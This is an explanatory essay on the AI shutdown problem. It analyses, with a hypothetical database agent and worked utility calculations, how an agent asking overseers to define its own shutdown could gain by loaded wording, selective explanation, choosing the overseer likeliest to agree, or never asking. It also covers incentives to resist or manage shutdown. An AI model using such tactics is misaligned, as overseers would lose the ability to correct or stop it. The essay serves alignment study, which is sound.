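# How an AI agent could manipulate people's answers when it asks them what counts as its shutdown

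## Why would an agent have to ask people what counts as its own shutdown?

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that stops when people tell it to, does not try to cause or prevent that instruction, and otherwise does its work competently. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, defines it in roughly this way and proves three theorems about why it is hard. According to these theorems, agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

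Formal work on the shutdown problem tends to take the meaning of "shut down" as given. But the definition an agent's builders wrote may no longer fit once the agent, or its picture of the world, has changed. One remedy is for the agent to ask people what they want the term to cover. However, the agent asking the question may also have a stake in the answer.

### Agents, goals and the off switch

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. To use this function, the agent needs a world model, which de Blanc calls an "ontology". The model represents what exists and how the agent's actions change it. For each available action, the agent multiplies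 the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. The utility function can only score what the model can describe, so an agent whose model doesn't include backups can't use a goal about finished backups.

By default, an agent like this resists being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct. The standard explanation appears in *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, the former online encyclopedia where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of this field. An agent that wants paperclips expects fewer of them if somebody turns it off, so it looks for ways to stay on.

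Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the property they wanted instead. A "corrigible" system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentive to resist. They set four minimum criteria:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
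3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The ban on manipulation comes with a warning that most possible utility functions would give the agent a reason to break it.

Soares and colleagues then studied a shutdown button as a small model of the problem. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then acts again. It has one utility function for normal work, $U_N$, and another for shutting down, $U_S$. If its observation falls in a set called $Press$, $U_S$ applies, and otherwise $U_N$ does. In the simplest version, $U_S$ is high if the agent's second action satisfies a condition called $Sh$, meaning "this constitutes a shutdown", and low otherwise.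 An agent that expects more utility if the button is pressed has a reason to get it pressed, and one that expects less has a reason to prevent that. One family of designs, utility indifference, therefore adds a compensating term to make the expected utilities equal.

In this model, $Press$ defines what counts as being told to shut down, and $Sh$ defines what counts as having done it. From here on, "the shutdown event" means whatever the agent's specification picks out under either definition. TIB's *Shutdown Problem*, a formal definition in the catalogue of the German National Library of Science and Technology, also uses separate variables for the human's request and for whether the system "and any subagents" has shut down.

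### One process becomes twelve

Suppose a company runs an agent to look after its databases. When the engineers built it, it ran as one process (a running copy of a program) on one machine, and they defined its shutdown event in exact terms to match. The request was "stop signal sent to process P", and the shutdown was "process P not running". Two years later, nobody has rewritten the definition, but the agent runs as twelve instances on several machines, and process P ended when those instances took over its work. The agent has also delegated jobs to other programs: a nightly backup, a long file transfer, and a script that buys storage when the disks fill up.

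In Case X, the operators pause five of the twelve instances for maintenance. Is that a shutdown request? In Case Y, all twelve instances have stopped, but the delegated jobs continue. Is the agent shut down?

Case X is a trigger question, about whether some human act counts as a request to shut down. Case Y is a completion question, about whether some state of the world counts as the agent being shut down. If the agent wrongly decides that the pause in Case X is not a request, its normal goals still apply, and pursuing them may well mean starting five new instances on other machines to keep up with the work. If it wrongly decides that Case Y is a complete shutdown, it earns the shutdown payoff while the script keeps spending the company's money. The agent also has to raise Case Y before its last instance stops, because afterwards nothing remains to ask the question or act on the answer.

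Taken literally, the old definition gives absurd results in both cases. Process P no longer exists, so no signal can reach it, and the agent has counted as shut down ever since the twelve instances replaced it. The engineers cannot have meant that. Somebody has to decide what "process P" refers to now before the definition can give a usable answer, and there are at least three candidates.

| "Process P" now means | Case X: a request? | Case Y: shut down? |
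|---|---|---|
| any one of the instances | yes | yes |
| all twelve instances together | no | yes |
| the instances and the jobs they delegated | no | no |

When the agent was one process with no helpers, these three were equivalent, so nothing the engineers wrote then favours one over another. Past practice is also consistent with either answer in Case X. Even if the operators used to pause process P for maintenance and the specification counted that as a request, pausing P stopped the whole agent, while pausing five instances leaves seven running.

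Others have run into both parts of this problem. Soares and colleagues concede at the end of their paper that specifying $U_S$ is itself difficult. An agent on a single computer can suspend itself to disk and cut the power, but it is less clear what an agent halfway through constructing a building should do. It could drop control of the heavy machinery at once, possibly endangering people nearby, or take down what it has built, which would keep parts of it active for hours or days. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* is firmer about a similar case. If someone presses the abort button while an AI is building nanomachines, the nanomachines have to switch off too, which amounts to answering "no" to Case Y. As for the trigger, Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) offers a new design for the button problem but explicitly leaves out how to make the agent's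 notion of "button pressed" match the operator's, and how to keep it stable as the agent learns more.

### Why the agent cannot work it out alone

The database agent went through an ontological shift, a change in the concepts of a world model that leaves an older definition without a clear application. De Blanc gives an example from physics. An agent has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how to score outcomes against its goal.

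Perhaps the agent could translate the old definition by formula, as de Blanc tried. His method searches for a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and another map back, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The agent then scores a new state by the old utility of the state it maps to, $U \circ \phi$. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs sent the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent's goal was still to be at the right-hand end.

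The middle square did not come through so well. The map sent it to the old second square with weight 0.503 and to the old third square with weight 0.496. Had the goal been "stand on the second square", the translated utility of the middle square would have been about one half. That is the trouble with Cases X and Y. They sit between things that the old model kept apart, and a score of one half reports how the two models line up. It leaves open what the operators want to happen. (De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it covers only a limited class of models.)

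Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why better mathematics might not close this gap. An agent might want as much diamond as possible and measure it by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. If it then learns that atoms have parts, it can know every physical fact about carbon-14, including its two extra neutrons, and still not know whether it counts as carbon. Dividing a thing into parts creates new cases where only some of the parts are present. Nobody had to classify these cases before, and whoever redraws the category decides them, deliberately or not. An operator could pause process P only as a whole, but can pause five of twelve processes. According to the same page, an agent is likely to change how it represents familiar things long before it discovers any new physics. Moving from one process to twelve is a very ordinary change of this kind.

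### Guess, play safe, or ask

The agent could guess what counts as its shutdown instead of asking. It could choose the simplest interpretation that fits, or the one it thinks most probable. This avoids interrupting people, but they won't find out about a wrong guess until it matters.

Or it could follow a conservative default, a rule that treats an ambiguous case as a shutdown case until a person says otherwise. In Case X, this means treating the pause as a shutdown request and stopping all twelve instances. In Case Y, "already shut down" would be the lenient verdict, so the cautious one is that the shutdown is unfinished and the delegated jobs must stop too. A conservative default therefore needs a broad definition of a shutdown request and a narrow definition of a completed shutdown.

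A default of this kind is attractive, but operators who wanted to patch five instances would lose all twelve, and if that happened every week they would probably remove the rule. Stopping is also not always harmless, as the heavy machinery example shows. Wentworth and Lorell's design has a related problem. Two subagents, one for normal work and one for shutdown, must agree on every action, or the system takes a default action. "Do nothing" is the obvious default, but the shutdown subagent might then veto everything, because doing nothing already satisfies its goal.

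The remaining option is for the agent to query an overseer, a person whose answers it is meant to act on, about the case. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a learning method that does this, called "Knows What It Knows". The learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and classifies a case only when all of them agree. When they disagree, it outputs a special symbol for "ambiguous", and a human supplies the label.

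Suppose the database agent's hypotheses are the three readings in the table. If the operators send a stop signal to every instance and every delegated job, that is a shutdown request under all three readings, so the agent doesn't need to ask. Case X is a request under some readings but not others, so it asks. If the answer is yes, the only reading left is the one under which a stop signal to any one instance counts. If the answer is no, that reading is eliminated, and the answer to Case Y then decides between the other two. So a reply about one morning's maintenance also fixes a definition that the agent will apply to cases nobody has mentioned.

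Suppose the overseer answers "yes" to Case X and "no" to Case Y, the cautious reply both times. None of the three readings allows that pair of answers, because each gives "process P" a single meaning for both purposes. Taylor and colleagues note that the method's useful guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct. Here the agent would have to notice that its whole list is wrong, define requests and completed shutdowns separately, and ask more questions.

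Yudkowsky's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, on Arbital, is about noticing that examples fit more than one concept, and it starts from how people do this. Someone looking at labelled cases may see several concepts the labeller could have had in mind, and will ask which one was meant. Yudkowsky separates this from the more familiar task of locating a concept's boundary by asking about edge cases, which assumes that the basic concept is right. A database agent that had settled on counting instances could ask whether pausing four of them counts as a shutdown request, then three, then two, and find a precise threshold without learning that the overseer cares about the delegated jobs.

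A reader's comment on that page objects that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say, so the real issue is the agent's motivation, not its ability to infer. This seems right when people already have a view. It is less clear for Case X, where the operators may never have thought about the matter and may form a view only when asked. The agent would then have to predict their answer to a particular question, worded in a particular way, and it would still be choosing the question and the wording.

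Yudkowsky thinks the agent has to refer such an ambiguity to the user only because it lacks the information to settle it automatically. He adds that "all standard worries about user queries would apply". Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists two of these worries, how to prioritise what to ask and how to avoid manipulating the user. A more basic worry, from the discussion of diamond, is that the agent's notion of "programmer" is also defined inside its world model, so a large enough shift in that model could leave it unsure whom to ask.

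An agent might manipulate people even if nobody designs it to. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if getting anything an agent wants involves its users, the agent has a default incentive to optimise the users along with everything else, and that an agent that follows instructions will expect to do better when the instructions are easier. Telling the agent not to affect its overseers doesn't solve the problem because, as Soares (2015) observes in *The Value Learning Problem*, any query that resolves an ambiguity affects the operator in some way.

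The agent can influence people's answers through which questions it asks, how it words them, and what it explains. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. He means this as an innocent failure, but an agent with a stake in the answers could do it on purpose. The agent could also truthfully describe Case X as either routine maintenance on a few instances or operators halting nearly half of the system, and the two wordings may get different answers. Explanation is the hardest of the three to avoid, because an overseer who has never heard of delegated jobs cannot judge Case Y until somebody describes them. Yet Soares warns that if a powerful search finds an extremely persuasive argument, showing it to a person and asking whether it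 is valid may spoil the label that the question was meant to obtain. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* treats the line between informing people and manipulating them as an unsolved problem.

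## Why would the agent prefer one answer to another?

An agent that acts on people's replies will usually expect to do better with some replies than with others. Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, attributes the problem to making the reply a variable in the quantity the agent maximises. Suppose builders tell an AI to choose the policy that makes it most likely to carry out its user's instructions. The AI can then raise that probability by getting easier instructions as well as by working better. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the builders have "just told the AI to optimize the user". If they had fixed the instructions beforehand, as a constant outside the formula, the AI could have raised the probability only by working better.

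The database agent is in the same position. It maximises the value of its work unless a shutdown event requires it to stop, and the overseer's answers determine what counts as a shutdown event, so the answers are part of the formula. The builders can't easily take them out, because they would have to settle Case X before the agent starts work, and the agent needs to ask about it only because nobody foresaw it.

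### From the question to the reward

Someone who asks a stranger for directions also does better with some replies than with others, but they want the correct reply, whatever it is, so they have no reason to steer the stranger. Causal influence diagrams can help distinguish this harmless interest from the kind that leads to steering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can affect another.

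The main rule is that influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal (a means to getting reward) only if the variable lies on a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this rule for agents that make a single decision. Its example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so opinions are on a path and the system may gain by changing them. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions if it can predict an emotional user's clicks more easily. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect the clicks, but no arrow runs to them from the system's decision, so the system can have no incentive to influence them.

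In Case X, the wording of the query affects the overseer's answer, which affects whether the pause is classified as a request. That classification affects whether the agent shuts down, and therefore its reward. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a shutdown problem by a similar chain, in which the agent makes a decision, a human does or doesn't request shutdown, the agent decides again, the system does or doesn't shut down, and the human is better or worse off as a result. Its example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which can shape the conversation so that nobody tells it to stop. The database agent can also affect whether a pause counts as a request, even if the operators pause exactly the instances they always meant to pause.

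Everitt and Carey's 2021 paper also gives an exact test for whether an incentive is present. Let $X$ be the variable and $d$ a decision the agent could make. An incentive to control $X$ exists if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent knows,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its actual decision. On the left, $X$ has the value it would have had under decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision still determines everything else. When $X$ is the overseer's answer, the test is to keep the agent's query as it is, substitute the answer that another wording would have got, and see whether the agent's expected utility changes.

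A path in the diagram doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the answer. The diagram might include an arrow from the question's wording to the overseer's answer even if the overseer would give the same answer whatever the wording. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule out incentives. Diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

A second rule covers the person asking for directions. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. The database agent doesn't meet this condition. The answer affects the reward through the agent's decision to stop, but it also determines whether the normal utility function $U_N$ or the shutdown function $U_S$ scores the outcome, which adds an arrow from the answer straight to the reward.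 The answer also changes what the agent will be trying to do later. An agent that expects its goal to change has to treat its future self rather like a different agent, whose actions it may want to influence. In Everitt and Hutter's paper, the diagram for such a case has a separate agent at each step.

### Rocks, diamonds and a user to avoid

Developers often train a reward function on human feedback because a good one is hard to write by hand. This makes feedback tampering possible, where an agent improperly influences the human input that trains or corrects it. Everitt and colleagues built a small gridworld, a simulated world of squares, to illustrate it.

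The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One special tile holds the reward per rock and another holds the reward per diamond, each either +1 or −1, and stepping on a tile flips its sign. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks instead. If the agent steps on a further tile, which represents the user, both settings go to their intended values. What the best policy does depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

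- A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises whatever reward it will actually receive, sets both tiles to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that scores future outcomes by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, walks around the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that also uses its present reward function, but plans as if no correction would affect its later actions, neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It ends up gathering diamonds, as intended.

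All three agents can influence their reward function, since even the well-behaved one changes it by visiting the user. On this account, an influence counts as tampering if it breaks a condition the designers were relying on. Here the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the settings. The builders of the database agent would need a comparable list for queries, which is much harder to write because they would have to specify which wordings and explanations are acceptable.

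The gridworld also leaves out the main risk with queries, which is that the agent can influence the answer. Its user always restores the correct settings, so the agent can avoid the correction but can't change its content. An overseer who has never thought about Case X could give different answers depending on how the agent asks, like a user tile whose effect depends on the direction from which the agent approaches.

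### Case X with numbers

This example uses invented numbers for Case X. On Monday, the agent asks the overseer whether a maintenance pause would count as a request. With probability 0.8, no pause happens that week and the agent's work is worth 10. With probability 0.2, the pause happens, and the agent can either carry on with seven instances, for a value of 4, or shut down, for a value of 0. The example assumes that the agent will obey whichever definition it ends up with, because once it has a request, under its specification, shutting down scores 0 and anything else scores lower.

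If the overseer says that the pause is not a request, the agent carries on either way and expects

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8.$$

If the overseer says that it is a request, the agent expects

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8.0.$$

This agent, a plain maximiser, therefore prefers the answer "not a request". That answer increases its expected utility by 0.8, the probability of a pause times the value it would lose by stopping. The agent also passes the test from the previous section, because changing only the answer changes its expected utility.

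The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about its work. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to a similar assumption in Thornley's theorems, that the agent is indifferent between courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate its shutdown button. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog's general preferences are a poor guide to its preferences after a command. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to comply after a request, and may also take the request as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. If the database agent counted steering an overseer as a loss of more than 0.8, it would not try to influence the answer.

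This is a fair point against the idea that every capable agent will resist shutdown, and Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether agents would resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The argument helps less with Case X, because it works best where people have clearly asked the agent to stop, and in Case X nobody knows yet whether they have. Thorstad notes that clearer instructions removed the resistance that researchers had seen in some models. But an agent can be disposed to obey requests without knowing what counts as one. Soares and colleagues warn that adding an explicit penalty for manipulation gives the agent a reason to look for ways of changing people's beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

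### Paying the agent not to care

The compensating term in utility indifference is supposed to remove the agent's stake in the request. Soares and colleagues write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the agent's two actions and $o$ for what it observes in between. Its utility is

$$U(a_1,o,a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o \notin Press \\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if } o \in Press \end{cases}$$

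and the compensating term is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O \notin Press;\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid O \in Press;\, a_1].$$

The first term of $f$ is the utility the agent would expect if no request came. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. When a request does come, the agent expects $U_S$ plus $f$. The two $U_S$ terms cancel, leaving $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O \notin Press; a_1]$, which is also what the agent expects if no request comes. So whatever the probability of a request, the agent ranks its first actions by the expected value of its normal work given that no request comes.

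In Case X, if the pause is not a request, no request can occur, so the formula's condition excludes nothing and the agent expects 8.8, as before. If the pause is a request, the condition excludes every world with a pause, leaving only worlds without one, where the work is worth 10. The payment gives the same result, since $f = 10 - 0 = 10$ and the agent therefore gets 10 if there is no pause, and 0 plus 10 if there is.

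The indifferent agent therefore expects 10 if the answer is "is a request" and 8.8 if it is "not a request", so it gains 1.2 from the answer that the plain maximiser was trying to avoid. The agent still has a preference about what counts as a request, even though it is indifferent to whether one happens.

In practice the agent would probably be choosing between wordings that shift the chances of each answer. Say a neutral wording gets "is a request" 30% of the time and a loaded one gets it 70% of the time, regardless of whether a pause later happens. Switching to the loaded wording raises the indifferent agent's expected utility from about 9.11 to about 9.58. For the plain maximiser it lowers it, from 8.56 to 8.24. (Both figures assume that the agent evaluates its options using the definition it will have after the answer. An agent that went on using its old definition would behave differently.)

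This is consistent with the theorem that an indifferent agent won't give up any normal utility to change the probability of a request, because the theorem measures normal utility conditional on no request, and the loaded wording raises that conditional value. Soares and colleagues describe the same flaw with an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected payoff given no press is 10. They call this a perverse incentive to "manage the news".

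In Case X, the operators' pause already coincides with the bad news, so the agent doesn't need the arm. It only has to get people to classify the pause as a press. Carey and Everitt observe that a utility-indifferent agent in effect assumes that a shutdown instruction cannot occur. So once the overseer has classified maintenance pauses as requests, the database agent would plan its week as if there were no maintenance, and might start a long file transfer that a pause would ruin.

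Arbital describes a similar failure in a simpler design. That design gives the normal and shutdown utility functions fixed weights, such as 75% and 25%, regardless of how likely the shutdown button is to be pressed. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though this gave the ticket a 75% chance of winning.

The table compares several designs on Case X. In the first three, the builders simply choose a number for the value of shutting down.

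| Design | Expects if "not a request" | Expects if "is a request" | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown worth 0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | "not a request" |
| Shutdown worth 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | neither |
| Shutdown worth 6 | 8.8 | 9.2 | "is a request" |
| Utility indifference | 8.8 | 10 | "is a request" |

The agent is neutral about the definition if it gets a reward of 4 for shutting down, because it would have earned the same by carrying on through the pause. Utility indifference gives it 10, which is what it would have earned in a week with no pause. But a reward of 4 would give the agent a reason to talk the operators out of their maintenance, since it would earn 4 in a week with a request and 10 in a week without one. In this example, no single reward for shutting down removes both the incentive to influence the definition and the incentive to prevent the request.

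The agent's preferred answer can also reverse without any change in its design. If the operators were installing faster disks, so that carrying on through the pause was worth 12, the utility-indifferent agent would expect 10.4 from "not a request" and 10 from "is a request". It prefers bad news to count as a shutdown request and good news not to. Soares and colleagues similarly conclude that, in the coin case, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads. To correct for the bias, overseers would therefore need to know both how the agent's builders handled the shutdown payoff and what the agent expects from the event it is asking about, rather than assume that it always favours staying on.

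Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem. Causal indifference, a later design, uses this kind of reasoning to consider what would happen if something outside the agent's control set the request.

### Questions about whether it has finished shutting down

Completion questions differ because the agent's stake in them depends on when it asks. Before any request, the utility-indifferent agent expects $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O \notin Press; a_1]$, which does not include $U_S$, so it has no preference about Case Y, in which all twelve instances have stopped but the delegated jobs continue.

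But Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this neutrality will always take an action that is slightly better for its normal work, no matter how much the action damages its ability to shut down properly. In their example, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and it wouldn't accept even a trivial inconvenience to make the machines stop on command. Likewise, the database agent would give up nothing to make sure that its backup job and its storage-buying script respond to a shutdown. It also wouldn't spend a minute of working time asking the overseer about Case Y in advance.

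Once a request has come, the agent acts on $U_S$ alone, and the answer now matters to it. Suppose a complete shutdown is worth 1, an incomplete one is worth 0, and the agent has a 90% chance of stopping every delegated job. If the overseer says that Case Y already counts as shut down, the agent gets 1 for certain. If the overseer says that the jobs must stop too, it expects 0.9. It therefore prefers the lenient answer, and the overseer is most likely to be in a hurry at this point. The same agent can thus lean towards a broad definition of a request at one time and, later, a narrow definition of what it has to stop.

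### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue for building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put obstacles in the agent's way and remove them in exchange for useful work. For example, the shutdown button might be in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An agent that can't break the lock would do its tasks to earn access. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal works as a tripwire. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops a variant in which shutdown is the primary goal and being helpful is the fallback.

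Soares and colleagues objected that an agent like this will manipulate people into shutting it down. In Case X, the agent has a reason to. If a pause counts as a request, it has a 20% chance of getting what it wants that week without earning it, so it prefers the answer "is a request". The utility-indifferent agent preferred the same answer, but only because the answer removed bad weeks from its calculation.

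Goldstein and Robinson reply that the objection could mean that the agents will harm people, or be useless because people keep switching them off. They see the manipulation in both cases as a sign of a badly designed environment. Suppose an agent that should be drawing cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that somebody will turn it off. It does get turned off, and its makers can change the next version so that misbehaving is less rewarding than doing the work. One way would be a slow shutdown, which cuts the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but leaves it just short of its goal. They argue that a critic could defeat the proposal only by showing that no suitable environment is possible. They also suggest using such agents only to test the development process and then deploying agents with other goals, though the deployed agents would lack the tripwire.

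For trigger questions, this is a reasonable answer. If the agent talks an overseer into treating maintenance as a shutdown request, the overseer will soon notice that the agent stops during maintenance, and the company loses some work. But the tripwire argument assumes that the agent really stops when it reaches its goal. If the agent persuades the overseer that Case Y is a complete shutdown, it has reached its goal as the overseer defined it, while the script keeps buying storage.

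Goldstein and Robinson consider shutdown easy to define compared with human flourishing, and suggest that an agent could aim to bring its computing use below a threshold. But somebody still has to say whose computing counts when there are twelve instances and the jobs they have delegated. Conitzer also has difficulty defining the goal. An agent that aims to press a button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and one that aims to be shut down might choose a destructive way to make that happen, so Conitzer considers a combined goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

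Conitzer also proposes a direct safeguard against manipulation, which is to run the agent in a deliberately weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment) with a shutdown button just outside. To get out, the agent might have to solve puzzles about other people's beliefs and intentions. These would be easier than manipulating a person, so an agent would switch itself off before it became dangerously persuasive. Conitzer's informal proof that the scheme works assumes that an easier way out exists for every dangerous capability, and Conitzer calls the proof's assumptions strong. This assumption looks especially doubtful when the agent asks people what counts as its shutdown, because choosing between two truthful descriptions of a maintenance pause may take less skill than solving any puzzle that a useful agent would fail.

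Strict answers in Case Y can be dangerous too. In a footnote, Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that comes to believe it is identical with all its copies, or even with all similar systems. It might then try to destroy the whole world to make sure that all of itself had shut down. If an overseer, meaning only to be careful, told the database agent that every program it had ever started was part of it, that would move the agent's definition in that direction.

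## What can the agent gain by choosing whether, whom and what to ask?

In the calculations for Case X, the question and the person answering it were fixed. In practice the database agent would also decide whether to ask, which overseer to ask, which other cases to mention and in what order. It can do all this without changing anybody's mind. If two overseers already disagree, the agent can ask the one who would give the answer it prefers.

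### Learning a goal by asking for it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that find out what to aim for while they are already aiming for it. They write an agent's whole life as a history, $h_n = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_no_n$, which lists its actions and the observation that follows each one. A reward function $R$ gives every complete history a number. A learning process $\rho$ is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the history is complete:

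$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

This covers a lot. "Adopt the goal that the overseer states" is a learning process, and so is "adopt whichever goal you wrote on the ground". The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ (its plan of action) with the highest value,

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n),$$

where $\xi$ is its prior, meaning how probable it considers each possible environment before it starts. The history appears twice in the inner sum. It is the thing that $R$ scores, and it also affects which $R$ does the scoring. An agent can therefore raise its value by earning more reward or by ending up with a more generous reward function.

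The paper's running example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, gets a definite answer and treats the matter as closed. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor function pays 1. The child follows the same rule throughout, but whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents:

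- The parents agree, and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. The process is uninfluenceable, because the answer depends only on a fact that the child can't change, and asking either parent reveals it.
- All four combinations of answers are equally likely. The process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
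- The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, and the child picks a career by picking a parent.

In the formal definition, a process is uninfluenceable if there is some $\eta$, a distribution over reward functions for each environment $\mu$, such that for every history

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

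The history matters here only as evidence about the environment. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n), \qquad e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy from every partial history $h_m$ onwards. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the family with four equally likely combinations shows that the reverse can fail. Take the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker function without knowing what the father would have said, so $\eta$ must make banking certain in that world. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes just as certain of the doctor function, so $\eta$ must make medicine certain in the same world.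 No $\eta$ can do both.

Armstrong's later post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that this middle case is fragile. If the child finds one parent's diary, the two kinds of disagreement will probably stop being equally likely, which makes the process riggable. The process would stay unriggable if both answers had a single cause. In the post's example, a ghost possesses whichever parent the child approaches, so reading the ghost's diary changes the child's expectations of both parents equally.

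If the company had a settled policy on maintenance pauses, any overseer the database agent asked would look it up. Case X is ambiguous because nobody wrote one. But the agent has read two years of its overseers' tickets and emails, from which it can learn how each is likely to answer. Suppose it initially thinks the operations manager and the security officer are each 60% likely to answer "not a request". With the earlier figures of 8.8 for that answer and 8.0 for the other, it expects 8.48 from asking either, so it has no reason to prefer one of them. If the old tickets then lead it to revise its estimates to 90% for the operations manager and 30% for the security officer, it expects 8.72 from asking the manager and 8.24 from asking the officer. It now has a reason to choose the manager only because it is better informed about its colleagues, which its builders presumably wanted.

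### The child in the gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also turned the example into a gridworld four squares by three. Money is one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope is one square south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and the agent asks a parent by stepping onto their square. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each move subtracts 0.1 under both. The first answer is final. An agent that hasn't asked anyone gives each function half weight.

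The researchers trained agents by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and repeated the training a thousand times for each set-up. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose correct goal is what the mother would say if asked, and they judged both agents by that standard. This counterfactual design is meant to remove the incentive to steer her answer.

| Parents' answers | Asking agent expects | Asking agent really gets | Comparison agent gets |
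|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, child doesn't know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the agent knows what the mother will say and is standing next to the money. It still walks to her and back, which takes five moves instead of one, because its rule gives it the banker function only after it has heard her say so. A database agent in this position would ask the operations manager about Case X to get the answer on record, even though it already knew the answer. Anyone reading the log would see that the agent consulted a human and did as it was told, but not that it had chosen not to ask the security officer.

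Walking over to ask makes more sense for an agent that might be switched off. The gridworld agent is correctly certain of the mother's answer, but a real agent could be wrong about its overseer. Most operators would rather be asked an unnecessary question than have the agent act on its prediction of their answer.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking them. Asking would leave it with the doctor function and at most 0.7, while an agent that hasn't asked can take the money and count half of its value, for a nominal 4.9. Judged by the answer the mother would have given, it has earned nothing and incurred the penalty for one move. Similarly, the database agent could notice that every overseer would call the pause a request, and then never raise the question. This is harder to spot than a loaded question because there is no question to examine.

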